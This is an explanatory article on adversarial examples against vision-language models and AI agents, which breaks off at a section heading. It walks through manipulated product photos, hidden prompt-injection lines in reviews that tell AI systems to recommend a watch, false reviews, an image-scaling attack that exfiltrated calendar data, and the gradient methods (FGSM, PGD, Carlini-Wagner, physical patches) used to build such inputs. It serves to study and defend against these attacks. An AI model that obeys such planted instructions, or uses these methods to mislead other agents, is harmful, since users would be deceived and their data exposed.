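# Adversarial examples and the trustworthiness of AI systems' inputs

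## What reaches an AI system, and three ways it can be misled

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The change is usually one that a person would not notice or think important, such as a faint pattern of noise over a photograph or a few extra words at the foot of an email. The term comes from image recognition, where attackers tried to make a model return the wrong label. Models now read web pages and screenshots, and some are connected to tools, which makes them agents. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system that takes in several kinds of input, keeps state over many turns, makes plans and changes its surroundings through tools. Because an agent can buy things and send messages, misreading an input can lead it to make a payment.

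An input channel is any route by which data reaches a model, such as a user's message, an uploaded image, a fetched web page, a tool's output, or a camera feed. A system with only digital inputs has no other access to the world, and other people can write to most of these channels. How well anyone can secure a channel depends on the attacker and on what happens to the data on its way in.

The problem is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word, while keeping the message readable. Spammers misspelled the words that filters penalised and added innocent ones. In 2005 they moved the text into attached images, and when filters gained software to read it, they covered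 the letters with noise. Many researchers hoped that nonlinear models would resist such tricks, but in 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues evaded those too, using gradients, which measure how a model's output changes with each small change in its input. That year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image networks and named adversarial examples. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that produced a wrong label.

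### From a file to a row of vectors

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. When someone sends it the photograph of a watch from a shop's product page, the photograph first arrives as a compressed file, a string of bytes. Software decodes the file into a grid of pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255, and some of the file's content is lost at this step. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for the company's Claude models, the service accepts four image formats, uses only the first frame of an animation and passes no metadata to the model. The model therefore never receives the date and place that a phone writes into its pictures, or a digital signature that travels as metadata. Any check of such a signature has to happen in ordinary software before the model runs.

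The software then resizes the image, because a model takes only a limited number of image pieces. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1075 by 1520 pixels. Claude models process images in squares of 28 by 28 pixels. The page would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 squares, but the limit for the company's standard-resolution models is 1,568. The software therefore shrinks the page to 924 by 1307 pixels and adds a blank strip at the bottom to bring the height to 1316, a multiple of 28. The resized page needs 33 × 47 = 1,551 squares, and its fine print may have become illegible.

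Other developers cut images up differently. OpenAI's *image cost calculator* gives 1,024 patches for a 1024 by 1024 pixel image. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 starts with 4,096 patches for an 896 by 896 pixel image and averages neighbouring ones until 256 remain.

A vision encoder, a network trained on images, turns the patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an openly available model in which a small second network then merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one vector of the length the language model uses for words. For text, software cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and looks up a vector for each. Both kinds of vector go into the context, the single sequence from which the model computes its answer.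 *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that in an earlier Qwen model, image vectors enter the context in the same way as the vector of any other token.

That one sequence holds the operator's instructions, the user's request, the text of the shop page and the photograph. Special marker tokens separate the parts, and the model learns during training to take account of them. But the markers are tokens like the rest, and the model has no separate, protected channel that identifies who wrote a given sentence.

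The model thus receives only the processed version of an input, while the person who vouches for it has often looked at the original. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes images that look harmless at full size but show written instructions once software shrinks them. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that such attacks work because scaling algorithms give some pixels more weight than others. Whoever controls the most heavily weighted pixels controls the shrunken image, whichever model receives it. Trail of Bits' engineers used this method to get a user's calendar data sent to an attacker's email address through Google's Gemini command-line tool. They needed a configuration that approved tool calls without asking the user, and they first had to work out which scaling algorithm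 each product used. Vertex AI Studio, another Google product, still displayed the full-size image, so a careful user who checked it would not have seen the instructions.

Web pages have a similar gap. A person sees the page as the browser draws it, but an agent may receive a screenshot or the text of the underlying markup, which can contain lines the browser never draws.

### Four meanings of "trustworthy"

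Somebody who calls an input trustworthy may mean that it comes from whom it claims to come from (authenticity), that nobody changed it on the way (integrity), that what it says is so (truth), or that the model represents in it what a person would see (faithful perception). The four are easy to run together because in ordinary life they tend to hold or fail together. On a product page each can fail while the others hold:

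- **Authenticity.** The seller's cousin signs a review as a satisfied customer and writes, correctly, that the battery lasts two days.
- **Integrity.** The shop's server crops and recompresses the maker's photograph. The picture is still the maker's and still shows the right watch, but the bytes are not the ones that the maker sent.
- **Truth.** A real buyer writes in good faith that the watch is safe for diving, and is mistaken.
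- **Faithful perception.** A genuine and accurate photograph shows 43 spare links for a watch strap, and the model counts 40. Anthropic warns that its models may give only approximate counts of many small objects, and may make mistakes on rotated images or images under 200 pixels.

Only one of these cases, the cousin's review, involves a deceiver, and even that one takes little malice. The cases matter for security because guaranteeing one property does little to guarantee the others. A digital signature can support a message's authenticity and integrity, but it still verifies if the message is false. A vision encoder that resists noise doesn't protect against a false review. Input also rarely reaches the model with its integrity strictly intact, because the system's own software resizes and pads the picture. The most one can ask is that the changes are known and were made by known software.

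### One product page, three attacks

Chu objects to grouping very different attacks as "adversarial inputs". The term covers both a perturbation aimed at the encoder and a poisoned document in an agent's memory, which need defences in different places. The objection is fair, and one page of search results is enough to show why. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to choose a watch from the page, and the seller of a poor watch wants the sale.

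The seller can alter the product photo. This is a misperception attack, which makes the model represent an input as something other than what a person sees. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tried it with a $50 watch. At first, all the commercial models they tested recommended a $440 Casio over it. The researchers then changed the cheap watch's picture so that vision encoders would place it close to a picture of a $10,000 Rolex. Their usual limit on such changes, the perturbation budget, is 8/255, so no colour value moves by more than 8 steps on a 255-step scale. Every model now recommended the cheap watch. They also put an altered picture of a candy watch into a screenshot of Amazon results, and ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, recommended it as "more premium" than its competitors. These are single demonstrations, so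 they don't establish a success rate.

In this attack, only faithful perception fails. The seller did upload the photo, nobody changed it afterwards, and a shopper who looks at it sees the actual product. Zhang and colleagues point out that training a model to be honest or to refuse bad requests does not help, because its answer is sensible given how it has represented the picture. The seller also doesn't need much of the page. In the test shop in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), the altered image covered 6.7% of the page area.

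The seller's second option is to put a line in a review, hidden from shoppers, that instructs any AI system reading the page to recommend this watch. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions placed in content it was only meant to read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) lists it as a risk even for a simple tool that summarises reviews, where planted instructions could promote one product or disparage another. In a test case from *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), the planted review is disguised as a community safety alert and includes a request for automated assistants to repeat its hazard claims in their own feedback. The attack succeeds if the agent posts a bad review of the product.

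This is a failure of authenticity, though a less obvious one, because the model acts on a stranger's sentence as though the user had written it. The account that posted the sentence may be real, and an order is neither true nor false. The failure happens inside the context, where the sentence is no longer firmly tied to its author. When the line is hidden, faithful perception fails too, since a person looking at the page would not see it.

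The seller can also leave the photo alone and simply lie. False evidence is content that leads the model to a wrong belief without giving it instructions. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, planted reviews that reported an invented hazard at competing firms and praised the attacker's listing. Their pages covered ten kinds of travel service, from taxi drivers to diving centres, and a quarter of the reviews on each page were fake. The models picked the attacker's listing for 60.4% of requests, compared with 0.7% on clean pages. Planted instructions did only slightly better, at 66.0%.

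Here the model reads the reviews as a person would, and they arrive unchanged, but what they say is false. They are also inauthentic, because the writers were never customers. The attack does not depend on this, since a real customer whom the seller paid to write the same words would do the same damage.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker can invent reviews without knowing anything about the model, but needs to know much more to alter a photo effectively. Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, or weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the weights and can compute the most damaging change directly, so white-box tests indicate the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's outputs at most.

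Even a black-box attacker knows something about the model. Biggio and Roli point out that the attacker knows what task the model performs and that an image model takes pixels. That is enough to find or train a similar model, called a surrogate, and prepare the attack on it. An attack transfers when it is computed on one model and succeeds against a different one. Zhang and colleagues attacked commercial models this way, using the weights of several public CLIP encoders (networks that match pictures with captions) and knowing nothing about the commercial models' weights.

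An attacker may also know about the defence, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive. Zendel and colleagues tested an added instruction that the agent must find independent support before it rejects a firm on safety grounds. Attack success dropped from 68.4% to 3.6%, but the test reused the same fake reviews. An attacker who knew the rule could spread the claimed hazard over more accounts, more sources and more varied wording, which the researchers did not test. The 3.6% therefore applies only to attackers who do not know about the defence.

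### What a success rate counts

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate means little unless the goal and the denominator are also given. Zhang and colleagues made 90 altered portraits of public figures, each meant to pass for another figure. Grok 4.2 named the intended wrong person in 54.4% of cases, which is the success rate for an attacker who wants that particular mistake. If the attacker only needs the model to fail to name the right person, the success rate on the same portraits was 95.6%.

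Other studies measure success differently. Zendel and colleagues count a success when the model names the attacker's listing as its main or only recommendation, then multiply the success rate by the share of planted texts that a filter lets through. With one commercial filter, the rate for their attack falls from 60.4% to 47.1%, while the rate for planted instructions falls from 66.0% to 10.6%. One score in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* counts clicks that land inside the product's box. Some of the paper's tests show each altered image on 25 shop pages, five for each position in the row.

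Average success rates also hide the effect of repeated attempts. A fraudster gets only a few tries at deceiving a bank clerk, who may remember the last one, and a story that works on one clerk may fail on the next. An attacker targeting a model can often practise on a downloaded copy or a closely related model, or else query the target itself from a private account. Failed attempts in one conversation do not ordinarily make the model harder to fool in the next, and the same weights serve every customer, so an attack that works in one customer's conversation may work in another's. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A defence that stops 95% of attempts leaves *p* = 0.05, which gives an attacker a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts.

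Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a guide, but measurements support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-known historical events and asked six models, five times for each photograph, whether the event was real. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, called the event fake in 37.5% of its answers. For seven of the eight photographs, every model gave the wrong answer at least once. An attacker can test variants in private and publish only one that works.

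An altered input that misleads one model can often mislead another. In an early test, Szegedy and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that one small classifier misread all of them, then fed the images to five other classifiers. The error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of classifiers. An attacker who uses a surrogate model to prepare inputs for a different target may therefore have to try several surrogates.

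A seller who rehearses the attack still cannot know how the user will phrase the request or which rival watches will appear on the page. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies a merchant who controls only its own product image, but it assumes access to the screenshot that the agent will receive, or to an equally stable page layout. It therefore assumes a more capable attacker than a seller who just uploads a photo and waits.

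## How an adversarial example is computed

To make a model mistake one watch for another, the seller must choose how far to move each colour value in the photo up or down, within the limit of 8 steps. A 224 by 224 pixel image, a common size for image classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 such values. Nobody could try all the combinations, but the calculus that engineers use to train a network also gives the direction to move every value at once.

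Write *x* for the original image as a list of numbers, *y* for its correct label and *θ* for the model's weights. The loss *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) measures how wrong the model's answer is, and it is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The attacker looks for the change *δ* that solves

maximise *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) subject to ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*.

Here ‖*δ*‖∞ is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may change every value in the image as long as none changes by more than the budget *ε*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that most of the famous attacks are approximate ways of solving this one problem.

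In this form the attack is untargeted, because any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular answer *t* and minimises *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *t*) instead. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) uses the same two optimisation problems for models that take text, images and sound together, with a separate budget for each kind of input.

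Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three ways to measure the size of a change: the number of pixels changed (L0), the straight-line distance between the two images (L2), and the largest change to any one pixel (L∞). They say that none matches human perception perfectly. For instance, shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel gives a large distance on all three, although hardly anyone would see it.

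### Why small changes add up

The attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each input value, whereas training software holds the image fixed and computes how the loss changes with each weight. The resulting list, here 150,528 numbers, is the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓ*L*. A positive entry means that raising that colour value raises the loss. Computing the whole list takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

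A linear model shows how much damage this information can do. Suppose the model multiplies each of the 150,528 inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and suppose every weight is 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative. The budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight and lowers each input that has a negative one. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the score moves by

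150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7.

Now suppose that somebody changes every input by the same amount but tosses a coin for the direction. Most of the pushes cancel, and the score typically moves by

√150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012.

If the model turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, the aligned change raises a probability from 10% to about 93%, while the random change raises it from 10% to about 10.1%.

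The ratio between the two results is the square root of the number of inputs, here about 388, because *n* aligned pushes add up to *n* times one push, while *n* random pushes add up to only about √*n* times one push. Random noise would have to be 388 times stronger to move the score by 4.7, which is twelve times the whole range from black to full brightness. A model can therefore tolerate a lot of ordinary noise in an image and still fail on a much fainter pattern computed for that image. With weights of the same size, quadrupling the number of pixels doubles the attacker's advantage over noise.

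Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form of this argument. With *n* inputs and an average weight size of *m*, the score can grow by *εmn* even though no single input changes by more than *ε*. They also proposed this as the explanation for the weakness of deep networks, but other researchers dispute that explanation.

### From one step to many

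Goodfellow and his co-authors turned the argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method. It treats the network as if it were linear around the image and spends the whole budget on every value:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)).

The sign function keeps the direction of each entry in the gradient and discards its size. The limit on changes applies to each input value separately, so changing a less important value by the full amount does not reduce how much the others can change.

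This is the most damaging change possible on a truly linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. That budget is large, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them after the change. At the same budget, a small deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

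One step works less well on photographs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked the Inception v3 classifier on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The fast method cut accuracy by half even at the smallest budget, 2 intensity levels out of 255. Accuracy then stayed about the same until the budget reached 32, and beyond that the noise began to destroy the picture for people too. The gradient describes the network only near the starting image, so a long step in a straight line can fail to fool it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) supports this explanation with the finding that networks behave less linearly along the direction of this attack than along a random one.

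The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and his co-authors did this in what they called the basic iterative method. The version that became standard is projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, as Mądry and his co-authors used it:

1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
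3. Move every value by a small step *α* in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring back any value that has gone too far. If a colour value was 120 in the original and the budget is 8, it must stay between 112 and 128. A step of 2 from 127 would give 129, so the value becomes 128.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times. Then, if time allows, start again from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

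In symbols, the third and fourth steps are

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₖ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*ₖ, *y*)) ),

where Π is the projection, the operation that brings values back within the budget.

The extra steps matter most against a network that has some resistance to attack. Mądry and colleagues tested a network trained on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. It labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly. A single step with a budget of 8 reduced its accuracy to 56.1%, seven smaller steps to 50.0%, and twenty to 45.8%. A robustness figure therefore depends on the attack used to measure it, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

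To gauge whether a better search would find much more damaging images than PGD does, Mądry and his co-authors restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They had no proof, and they acknowledged that there might be isolated, much more damaging points that following gradients would not reach.

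Carlini and Wagner turned the question around. Instead of fixing the budget and asking how much damage it allows, they asked for the smallest change that produces a chosen label *t*:

minimise ‖*δ*‖ₚ + *c* · *f*(*x* + *δ*), where *f*(*x*′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ *Z*(*x*′)ᵢ − *Z*(*x*′)ₜ , −*κ* ).

*Z* stands for the logits, the raw scores that the network computes for each label before it converts them into probabilities. While another label outscores *t*, *f* is positive, and the search works to close the gap. The number *κ* sets how far ahead *t* must be before the search stops increasing its lead. The constant *c* sets how much weight the search gives to a convincing mistake relative to a small change. The attack fails if *c* is too small, and it changes the image more than it needs to if *c* is too large. Carlini and Wagner found a suitable value by trial, in 20 rounds of 10,000 steps each, for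 a total of 200,000 steps for one image, compared with one step for the fast method.

Their use of logits made a large difference. Among the seven versions of *f* they compared, the worst needed changes about three times as large as the best. When a network is confident, its probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the image. For one version based on probabilities, the average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search was therefore far too large for the rest of it.

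They also had to make sure that the result was a valid image. To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, they wrote it as ½(tanh(*w*) + 1) and searched over *w*, which can be any number. They then rounded the values to whole colour steps. Because their changes were so small, rounding could undo the attack, and when it did, they repaired the image one pixel value at a time. In an extreme case against Inception v3, the attack succeeded by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one step out of 255.

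### Attacks without the weights

All these methods need the gradient, which an attacker can compute only with the weights. An attacker who can reach a model only through a web service needs a substitute for the gradient, obtained either from another model (a surrogate) or from the service's answers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, call an attack that queries the target "gray-box", because the target's answers reveal information about it, and reserve "black-box" for attacks that use only a surrogate. Many other researchers call both kinds "black-box".

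In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD or a similar method on a surrogate model. If no suitable public model is available, the attacker can train a surrogate to imitate the target by submitting many inputs to the target and using its answers as labels.

The success of an attack computed on a surrogate depends heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. The hardened CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's experiment kept 50.0% accuracy against seven steps of PGD computed with its own weights. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attack came from a second network that had been hardened separately in the same way, and 86.0%, almost as high as on clean images, when it came from a network of the same design with ordinary training.

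Attackers can improve transfer by attacking several surrogates together, so that the change does not depend on the quirks of one. They can also shift or resize the image at random during the computation, or require the surrogate to misclassify it by a larger margin, which *κ* sets in Carlini and Wagner's method. It is less clear whether taking many small steps helps or hurts transfer. Some experiments covered in the survey by Zhang and Zhou's group found that examples from iterative attacks transfer worse than those from single-step attacks, while others found that better guidance of the gradient removes this disadvantage.

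The other approach is to estimate the gradient from the target's answers. If a service returns probabilities, the attacker can raise one colour value slightly, lower it slightly, and compare the two losses:

∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ [ *L*(*x* + *h* at position *i*) − *L*(*x* − *h* at position *i*) ] / 2*h*.

Doing this for every value in a 224 by 224 image takes 301,056 queries for a single step of PGD. Practical methods change many values together in random directions and average the results, or they restrict the change to a coarse pattern with far fewer numbers to estimate. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original, checking along the way that the answer stays wrong.

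Queries cost money, and the operator can see them. A service can therefore limit how many an account may send or look for long runs of nearly identical images. With a transfer attack, the operator sees no queries until the attack is first used. An attacker can also combine the two methods by preparing several images on a surrogate and using a few queries to find out which one works.

### Moving one image's vector towards another

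A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a vision-language model can answer any question about a picture in any words. The attacker often doesn't know what the question will be. Attacking the vision encoder is therefore more convenient, because the language model receives the encoder's vectors whatever the user asks.

The altered watch photo in the first section came from an attack of this kind. Zhang and colleagues choose a target picture, such as the Rolex, and look for the image *x*′ that solves

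maximise Σ Sim( *f*(*x*′), *f*(target) ) subject to ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ *ε*,

where the sum runs over several public encoders *f*. Sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The method is PGD, run for 15,000 steps, with random changes to the image along the way to improve transfer. The researchers deliberately invented nothing new, since they wanted to know what the simplest known attack could do.

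The target can be text instead of a picture. CLIP encoders map images and captions to the same vector space, so an attacker can alter a photograph to move its vector closer to that of a phrase. Zhang and colleagues used the phrase "fake news" as the target for the photographs of historical events.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) assumes the same kind of attacker, who computes everything on a public CLIP model and never queries the victim model. The attack's success then depends on whether the victim's encoder represents images in a similar way. According to Zhang and colleagues, changes that make a model misrecognise a picture transfer between models more reliably than changes that try to make it follow a hidden instruction or break its rules.

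### Printed photographs, turtles and road signs

In the attacks described so far, the attacker can set the exact values in a file. An attacker who can only alter a scene in front of a camera has less control, because the angle, the light, the printer and the sensor all change the values before they reach the model.

Kurakin and his co-authors tested whether adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed. They printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the pictures out automatically and ran them through the Inception v3 classifier. A large fraction of the altered images still fooled it, although nobody had adjusted them for printing. The conditions were mild, with indoor light and the camera pointing almost straight at the page. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that images made with a one-step method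 survived the process better than those made with iterative methods. Iterative methods produce finer patterns, which a camera blurs first.

The unadjusted attack did worse in a later test. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), printing destroyed the changes made by both the one-step method and PGD, and the classifier labelled the photographed images correctly. When the researchers computed the loss from photographs of the printouts, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The test used only six images, too few to establish how often an unadjusted attack survives printing, but it shows how much an attacker gains by taking the printer into account.

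Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had already found a general way to do that. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for one image that works on average over many viewing conditions:

maximise the average, over conditions *g*, of log *P*(target | *g*(*x*′)) − *λ* · *d*(*g*(*x*′), *g*(*x*)).

Each *g* represents a view of the object with a particular angle, distance, lighting and camera noise. The first term rewards the target label, the second penalises visible differences in colour, and *λ* sets the balance between them. At each step, the software draws a batch of random conditions, computes the gradient through each and adjusts *x*′ in the average direction. For solid objects, *x*′ is the surface colouring, and *g* includes rendering the object from a given side.

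They used the method to make a 3D-printed turtle designed so that Inception v3 would classify it as a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in 2. It classified a printed baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and correctly as a baseball in 10. It had classified both objects correctly in their ordinary colouring. Making an adversarial example work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change.

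The method also works on digital images that are never photographed. In simulation, Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images to withstand random rescaling, rotation, shifting, noise and brightness changes. On average, the classifier gave each image its target label under 96.4% of the random conditions. Automatically resizing uploads is therefore weak protection against an attacker who expects it.

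In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. To compute the stickers, they used a mask to confine the changes to patches that looked like graffiti, added a loss term that favoured printable colours, and included both real photographs of signs and simulated viewing conditions. The attack succeeded in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

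These figures are often repeated without the set-up behind them. The researchers had built the classifiers themselves and had full access to the weights, and their software cropped each picture to the sign before classifying it. A car also has to find the sign in the whole scene, which is a detector's job. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that these stickers did not work on the detectors of the time. Eykholt and his co-authors replied that their study did not cover detectors, and that they had since extended the attack to one called YOLO. Neither side's result gives a failure rate for a complete car.

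Other attacks alter the camera instead of the object. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker of small dots that goes on the camera, so the attacker needs access to the camera but not to every sign it might record.

Stickers on a sign are an example of a patch attack. The attacker may change only a limited area but can change it as much as they like. The patch is therefore visible, but people have no reason to care about it. In an early case, researchers printed a pattern on spectacle frames to fool face recognition. If the attacker averages over many backgrounds while computing the pattern, the same patch can work in scenes they have never seen.

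### Text and sound

An attacker can change a colour value slightly, for example from 120 to 121, but can only replace a token such as "watch" with another token. An attacker with the weights can still compute the gradient with respect to a token's vector. But moving the vector slightly along that gradient gives a point that matches no token, so the attacker can't type it into a web page.

The attacker therefore has to search over substitutions. Twenty positions and a list of 100,000 tokens allow 10¹⁰⁰ different texts, which is too many to try, so the attacker needs a way to choose candidates. One way is to use the gradient. If swapping token *a* for token *b* changes the vector from *v*ₐ to *v*ᵦ, the loss changes by roughly (*v*ᵦ − *v*ₐ) · ∇*L*. This estimate is rough because token vectors lie far apart, so the attacker uses it only to draw up a shortlist, then runs the model on each candidate,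 keeps the best and repeats. The result is often a string of odd fragments, which a filter or a reader may notice. Another way is to have a second language model propose rewordings and improve them based on the target's answers. This method doesn't require access to the target's weights and tends to produce fluent text.

Text also has no budget like 8/255. Counting changed words is a poor substitute, since replacing "safe" with "unsafe" changes one word but reverses the meaning, so a model that changes its answer has not made a mistake. Researchers have to judge whether the meaning is preserved, or use another model to do so. Many attacks do not need this check, because the attacker adds their own text and does not have to preserve anyone else's.

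Sound is closer to images, because a recording is a long list of numbers and the attacker can follow the gradient to change each one slightly. If the sound has to travel through a room, the attacker can average over echoes and background noise, as Athalye and his co-authors did over camera angles. Early attacks on voice assistants used sounds that a phone recognised as a command and people heard as noise. Carlini and Wagner point out that these are not strictly adversarial examples, because they do not resemble any ordinary recording. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that a command could be hidden in a song, which would be an adversarial example in the strict sense. Researchers have studied sound much less than images. Of the 65 works on multimodal models that Jain and colleagues characterise in full, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio.

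## Why models have adversarial examples

Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a network's output, but this does not explain why training leaves the network sensitive to such faint patterns. Goodfellow and his co-authors explained the sensitivity by the nearly linear behaviour of networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, object that less linear networks have not turned out more robust, and that some adversarial examples lie where the network is far from linear. Later explanations attribute adversarial examples to the training data, high-dimensional geometry, or the way networks store what they learn. The cause matters for defence, because better training might remove a fault in a network but could not remove a property of every possible classifier.

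### Faint patterns that carry real information

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the faint patterns are genuine evidence about what a picture shows. By a feature they mean any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry something looks. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of *y* · *f*(*x*) > 0.

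The feature is robust if this stays true when an attacker picks the worst change within the budget for every image:

average of min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) > 0.

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary images, but a small change to an image can make that feature point to a wrong answer. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones.

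To test the idea, the researchers built a training set in which every label looked wrong. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, then altered each training picture slightly so that this classifier would give it the next label on the list, and relabelled the picture to match. They labelled a photograph of a cat, altered towards "deer", as a deer, although a person would still see a cat. Each change had an L2 size of at most 0.5, or about 2.3 colour steps per value if spread evenly. The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

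The new network classified 43.7% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had learned from the visible shapes, it would have called real cats deer and scored close to zero. It must have learned from the patterns that the attack had added, which must also help identify real deer. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, accuracy was 63.3%. On nine groups of ImageNet classes, accuracy was 64.4% in the first version of the experiment and 87.9% with random labels.

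This could also explain transfer, since two networks trained on similar data would pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also the ones the original attack fooled most often.

Other researchers repeated and varied the experiment. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the attack had added faint traces of robust features to the images. He trained a linear model on the randomly labelled set using only robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean test images, so leakage accounts for part of the result on that set. On the set with shifted labels, the same method gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% result from that set is better evidence.

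Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a different attack produces adversarial examples from which a network learns nothing useful for classifying clean images. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained for the same task, still gave the right answer. With changes limited to 8/255, the attack fooled the target in 98.6% of cases but a newly trained network in only 0.8%, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network trained on his mislabelled pictures got 2.5% of clean images right, because it had learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels.

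He also built a task with no fragile evidence. Each image was entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value on this task. But a network trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust if training stopped early.

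Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they accepted such "bugs" exist and had never claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because a bug-free network would still use fragile evidence that does predict the label.

How real that evidence is depends partly on the training method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made images that contained only the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier, then trained networks on them with three methods that use no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. With the least successful method, the networks reached only 30.7% of the accuracy that the method gives on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 79.1% for robust features. Adversarial examples transferred well between network designs trained the same way but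 poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

Li and colleagues also weakened a second piece of evidence. Ilyas and colleagues had made a training set restricted to the features that a hardened network uses. Ordinary training on it produced a classifier with 21.85% accuracy under attack at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with zero for ordinary training on the original images. Li and colleagues retested this kind of training set with AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, at a budget of 4/255 per value. Robustness was low when training used labels and fell to 0.23% with the worst of the other training methods. Restricting the training data in this way does not seem to be enough to make a network robust.

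### The geometry of many dimensions

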